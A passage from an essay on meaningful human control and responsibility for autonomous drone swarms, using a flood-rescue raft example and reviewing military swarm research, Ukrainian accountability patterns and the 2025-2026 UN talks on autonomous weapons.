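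A drone that hovers and keeps broadcasting its height draws the others towards that height, like the faulty drone C in the consensus example. A stopped drone should therefore keep reporting its position so that the other drones can avoid it, but mark its values so that the other drones leave them out of their averages. To clear the air around the hospital, the operator has to close that area to all 60 drones, including those not yet near it.

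## When human control is meaningful and who is responsible

An operator may be able to stop all 60 flood drones at any moment but not know enough to tell when they should stop. The standard of meaningful human control therefore requires understanding as well as influence. The phrase became popular in debates about autonomous weapons. According to Verbruggen, it has fierce opponents there, and even its supporters disagree about both what it means and how to use it.

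The same problem arises in a rescue once a swarm can do something irreversible. Suppose 20 of the flood drones each carry a life raft that inflates on the water but is heavy enough to injure anyone it hits. One drone drops its raft on a swimmer. Whether somebody was in control of that drop depends on how one reads the standard.

### What the standard might require

The strictest reading of meaningful human control requires a person to approve each act. For example, an operator might look at a picture of the water before every drop and press a button to approve it. But Verbruggen warns that people who make the final decision may have lost track of the situation, or may accept a machine's recommendation without examining it. An operator who approves 20 drops without looking at the pictures still formally meets the requirement to approve each one.

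On a looser reading, human control requires only that a person set the purpose of the mission and be able to abort it at any time. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, a study of how armed forces think about swarms, describes this view as central to the positions of many states, including the United States. How much control this gives the operator depends on how much time there is to abort. If a drone releases its raft two seconds after choosing a spot, the operator can prevent the accident only if they are watching that drone at that moment.

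Control can also be spread over planning and use. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a literature review on drone swarms in disaster response, summarises Merel Ekelhof's research on how armed forces select and attack targets. Even without autonomous weapons, many people share the work, from finding a target to assessing the result, and no single person has full control at any point. By analogy, the raft drop could be under control because one group chose the drop area, another tested the release mechanism and the operator supervised the flight. However, each of them can blame the others. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, in which harm has clearly occurred but nobody can fairly be blamed.

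The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. As Longo explains them, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts ("tracking"), and people must be able to trace its actions to someone who understands what it can do and its possible effects ("tracing").

The raft drop can fail either condition. People want rafts to save lives without hurting anyone. A drone that drops a raft wherever it detects a person in the water responds to only the first half of that reason. A drone whose program checks for swimmers stops responding to the facts if its lens is muddy. Tracing fails if an engineer knows that rafts drift 10 metres in the wind, the operator knows where people are swimming, and nobody knows both.

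Longo allows an institution to supply the understanding instead of a person. That seems too generous here, because the rescue service as a whole had both pieces of information and still couldn't have foreseen the accident. The two conditions explain why pressing a button is not enough and why nobody has to steer every drone. They don't specify how responsive a system must be, and Longo lists the difference between meaningful and merely procedural control as an open research question.

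### The argument from numbers

One argument holds that large swarms cannot meet the standard at all:

1. A grave act, such as one that could kill or injure someone, needs a human judgement about that particular act.
2. One person cannot judge each act of a large swarm in time.
3. Therefore, a large swarm that performs grave acts is not under meaningful human control.

Simple arithmetic supports the second premise. If 60 drones each report a person in the water within five minutes, one operator has at most 5 seconds for each report. If a careful look takes 20 seconds, the operator can check only 15 reports in that time and needs 20 minutes for all 60. Four operators could keep up, but a swarm that sent 600 reports in the same five minutes would need 40.

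However, most reports don't lead to a grave act. Suppose that only six of the 60 people need a raft. The others are already holding on to something, so a drone only has to send their positions to the boats. The operator then has 50 seconds for each drop. Meaningful control depends on how quickly grave acts come up, and a swarm of 600 drones that only take photographs may produce fewer of them than five drones with rafts.

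This reply is incomplete because, even if a person must approve every raft release, the software still determines which people appear on the operator's screen. If it recognises 80 per cent of the people in the water and reports 60, it has missed about 15. Failing to help someone can be as serious as dropping a raft badly, and the operator can't judge an omission without knowing about it.

### Judging a plan instead of each act

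One can also deny the first premise and say that human judgement may apply to limits and plans. The operator could authorise up to six drops over the flooded park until 15:00, provided nobody is within 10 metres of the drop point. A fire chief who tells a crew to break down every locked door in a burning house doesn't inspect each door, and few people would say the chief has lost control of the crew.

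Longo cites the philosopher Maureen Sie, whose view of responsibility supports this reply. Sie compares responsible action to taking part in traffic. People need not exercise continuous conscious control, but they must generally recognise the reasons that matter, respond to them as their role demands, and answer for what they do.

The difficulty is that plans go out of date. At 14:20, volunteers may start swimming out from the bank to help, and drops that were sensible at 14:00 become dangerous. Suppose that something happens about once every two hours, at random, that would have changed the operator's decision. The chance that a plan is out of date after a time $t$, in hours, is

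$$1 - e^{-t/2}$$

This gives 39 per cent after an hour but 8 per cent after ten minutes. If the authorisation expires every ten minutes and the operator takes a minute to review it, the reviews use 10 per cent of the operator's time, whether the swarm has 60 drones or 600. But a larger swarm can drop more rafts between reviews, so the plan needs a cap on total drops as well as an expiry time.

Even a fresh plan works only for conditions that the machines can check. A drone may be able to detect whether anyone is within 10 metres, but it is much harder to specify in advance when a raft is worth the risk to a weak swimmer nearby. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes a similar judgement in the duty of parties to an armed conflict to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The first premise is still plausible for acts that depend on such judgements.

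### Hälterlein's critique of military swarms

Hälterlein raises a more basic doubt about whether a plan can determine what a swarm does. He read strategy papers, think-tank reports, manufacturers' statements and robotics research, mostly from the United States. In his view, armed forces imagine swarms as almost alive. An influential 2000 study by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, drew on ants, bees and wolf packs. The US Department of Defense flew 103 of its small Perdix drones in a 2016 test and said that the drones shared a "distributed brain".

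Armed forces want the adaptability of natural swarms, but Hälterlein argues that they also get the unpredictability. A small change in one part can have a large effect on the whole. He concludes that neither a supervisor who can abort the mission nor preprogrammed instructions can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks.

The military answer is to state the commander's intent and leave the details to the swarm. Hälterlein describes this as a balance between too little control, which leaves harmful behaviour unchecked, and too much, which stops the swarm from adapting or may even cause the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. He thinks the result is a hybrid form of control, shared by the person and the machines, that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) does not accommodate well.

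His warning about relying on a human supervisor is well founded, but his conclusion is weaker than it seems, because no form of control eliminates risk, not even a pilot in every aircraft. What matters is how much risk remains. His comparison with nature is also limited, because engineers can give a swarm a geofence, which starlings don't have. The geofence holds however the drones flock, as long as each drone can brake and knows its position. His objection is stronger against limits on the behavior of the whole group, because limits on individual drones don't guarantee that the group will stay within them.

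Arquilla and Ronfeldt, early advocates of military swarms, were also more cautious than some of their successors. Hälterlein reports that they doubted whether such swarms should be fully autonomous and thought that somebody had to keep an overview. He wants to keep legal standards for swarms but leaves open who should answer for a particular act, so his analysis would not help much in deciding who is responsible for the injured swimmer.

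### Three patterns of accountability in Ukraine

How a swarm combines its members' information into a decision affects who can answer for the result. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli distinguishes three patterns he sees in the war in Ukraine.

In one arrangement, a small group acts only if the conditions for every member are met, and people explicitly confirm each step. According to Oktenli, small Ukrainian drone teams worked roughly like this early in the war. In a second arrangement, a large operation succeeds if enough of its members reach their targets, and the loss of many others is part of the plan. He thinks Ukraine is moving toward this as software does more of the coordination. In the third, a lead element coordinates and the others follow. Analysts have often described Russian long-range attacks this way.

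| Pattern | Record it leaves | Where responsibility lies |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmations by people | A chain of individual confirmations | With the people who confirmed, so it is fairly easy to trace |
| Success of the group | The behaviour of the group, without a clear sequence of human decisions | Spread over the whole operation |
| Leader and followers | None described; it would need the leader's settings and who chose them | With whoever set up the leader, if that person understood what the followers would do |

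The raft drones could follow any of these patterns. If two people had to confirm each drop, investigators could ask both what they saw. If the rescue service counted the operation as a success once 15 of 20 rafts had landed near someone, the log might record 16 good drops and one injury, but no decision about the drop that caused the injury. If 19 drones copied the leader's aim and the leader's position was wrong by 30 metres, that one error would put all 20 rafts in the wrong place.

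Oktenli argues that designers set the point at which a human decides before the swarm flies, and that a commander cannot add one afterwards. He therefore wants lawyers to examine the decision rule during the legal review already required for new weapons. This proposal is useful, but the pattern of control may change during a flight. A swarm that replaces a lost leader by itself, as some of the robots in Brussels did, also has to record which vehicle was leading at each moment. Otherwise, investigators might examine the settings of a drone that was already in the water and no longer leading.

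He offers fairly little evidence for the patterns. He cites other analysts' general descriptions and doesn't examine the records of any incident. In his opening example, Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, each of the roughly 100 drones reportedly had its own pilot, which makes them a fleet rather than a swarm.

He also explains why a complete record is not enough. A tamper-proof log may show when sensors disagreed, how confident the software was, and whether its assessment kept changing, but it cannot show whether the sensors were right. If an opponent distorts a swarm's information slowly over several weeks, the log will look orderly. During a flood, a faulty position correction could have the same effect without any opponent. Besides the log, investigators therefore need evidence about the quality of the data.

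### What a rescue operator can see, contest and override

Longo wrote his review as part of STEADFAST, a Dutch research project on swarms for soldiers and emergency services. One of his main examples is remote triage, in which drones help decide who should receive care first. The screen might show each casualty's priority and a confidence score. He cites a study in which a drone's heart rate estimates had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and a third of the recordings produced no result. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the measurements.

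At that failure rate, a swarm that examined 60 people would get no heart rate for about 20 of them. If the software estimated the missing values and showed "urgent, 80 per cent" for everyone, the operator could not tell which scores were based on a measurement. Longo recommends making such uncertainty visible. For the flood, that means marking estimated values, showing where sensor readings conflict, and shading the places no camera covered.

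Longo warns that explaining a decision is of little use if nobody can review or correct it. A "check again" button that sends a second drone lets the operator challenge a score, whereas a longer list of reasons may not. He also wants the people the system sorts to be able to challenge it. Someone on a roof can hardly dispute a score during a flood, although a drone could respond to a wave or a shout. After the flood, residents could object to the rule that determined whom the swarm helped first.

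Operators must also be able to see why the machine changes what it does on its own, and to override those changes. But an override can do harm if it makes a person appear to be in charge without giving them the means to be. Longo cites research listing four requirements for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An operator with a working override button and 5 seconds per casualty has the power to change the outcome but probably lacks access to the relevant information.

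If something then goes wrong, the log may show only that the operator approved the priority at 14:32. The operator becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. A fairer log would also record that the heart-rate reading was missing and how many other cases were waiting.

Longo suggests assigning duties by role. For the injured swimmer, that could work as follows:

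- The interface engineers answer for a screen that hid how far rafts drift in the wind.
- The operator answers for ignoring a clear warning about swimmers.
- The commander answers for allowing drops in a crowded part of the river.
- The rescue service answers for sending out an operator it had not trained.

More than one of these may be true. A list of roles can become another way to spread the blame unless someone is responsible for noticing duties that nobody has. Longo wants reviews after an incident to distinguish among people who were overloaded or lacked the skill, people who knowingly broke a rule, and people who had reasonable grounds to disagree with the rule. Retraining might help an overloaded operator, but it would not fix a bad rule.

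These proposals are untested. Longo reviewed literature he selected for its relevance and calls his design recommendations working hypotheses. Many of the triage studies he cites used healthy volunteers, simulated injuries or small samples.

### The rules at the end of 2026

United States policy on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Hälterlein). The word "appropriate" gives a commander the flexibility to have a person approve every attack in one situation and only set limits in another, but an outsider can't tell from the phrase alone whether one operator for 60 armed drones would be acceptable.

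Under Part 107, the US rules for small civil drones, a named remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. A person may normally pilot only one drone at a time, so a drone show or a swarm with a single pilot needs special permission. Naming a pilot gives investigators someone to question first, but it cannot ensure that the pilot knew enough to use that authority. The Melbourne pilot, who worked under Australian rules, had nobody to explain the wind reading on the screen.

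According to Longo, the EU AI Act classifies emergency dispatch and patient triage systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. These rules could cover software that ranks the people a rescue swarm finds.

The international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from 1980. Its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, these weapons require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft recommends several ways to ensure this:

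- People limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out on its own.
- The system cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.

The draft also states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It caps the number of attacks that a weapon makes by itself, which implies that people may exercise their judgement by setting limits rather than by deciding on each attack.

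The draft never mentions swarms, but it defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other components, so an entire swarm could count as one system. A limit of two attacks would allow a swarm of 60 drones two attacks in total if it applied to the whole swarm, but 120 if it applied to each drone. It is also unclear whether a swarm that autonomously moves half its drones to another district has changed its mission or merely carried it out.

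The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair's summary, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, lists human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility among the agreed elements. It doesn't mention swarms either. Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had caused late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, so details from the December draft may not be in the final version.

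The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had unsuccessfully proposed starting negotiations on such rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol at the end of the two years.

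### For and against a binding rule

The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for a treaty at the conference, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. In October, 163 states had supported a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. But decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block them.

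Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that a shared rule would make the law clearer and prevent many national interpretations from weakening it. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Anews also reports that the UN human rights office warned that, without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain weapons that target people.

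Opponents point out that existing law already applies to these weapons, which supporters do not deny. In the United Nations transcript, Russia says it sees no convincing case for additional restrictions, that autonomy can reduce the harm weapons do, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye's concern, in another United Nations transcript, is narrower. It does not read "control and human judgment" in the experts' report as a new legal standard or a demand for constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use.

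Türkiye's second point is reasonable for swarms, since a person who had to direct every movement of 60 drones would not be controlling a swarm. Russia's position is harder to defend. If every state chooses its own method, a state that lets one tired officer approve an attack every 5 seconds can claim to have met the standard, and other states have no agreed measure for disputing that claim.

A treaty banning weapons that people cannot meaningfully control would not settle the matter by itself, because it would need to define "meaningfully" and countries could sign it while interpreting the word differently. For swarms, a more precise rule could limit how many attacks the whole group may make before a person reviews the plan, and require a record of who set that limit and what they knew. Inspectors would still have trouble verifying compliance from outside, because the same drones can run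 different software the next day.
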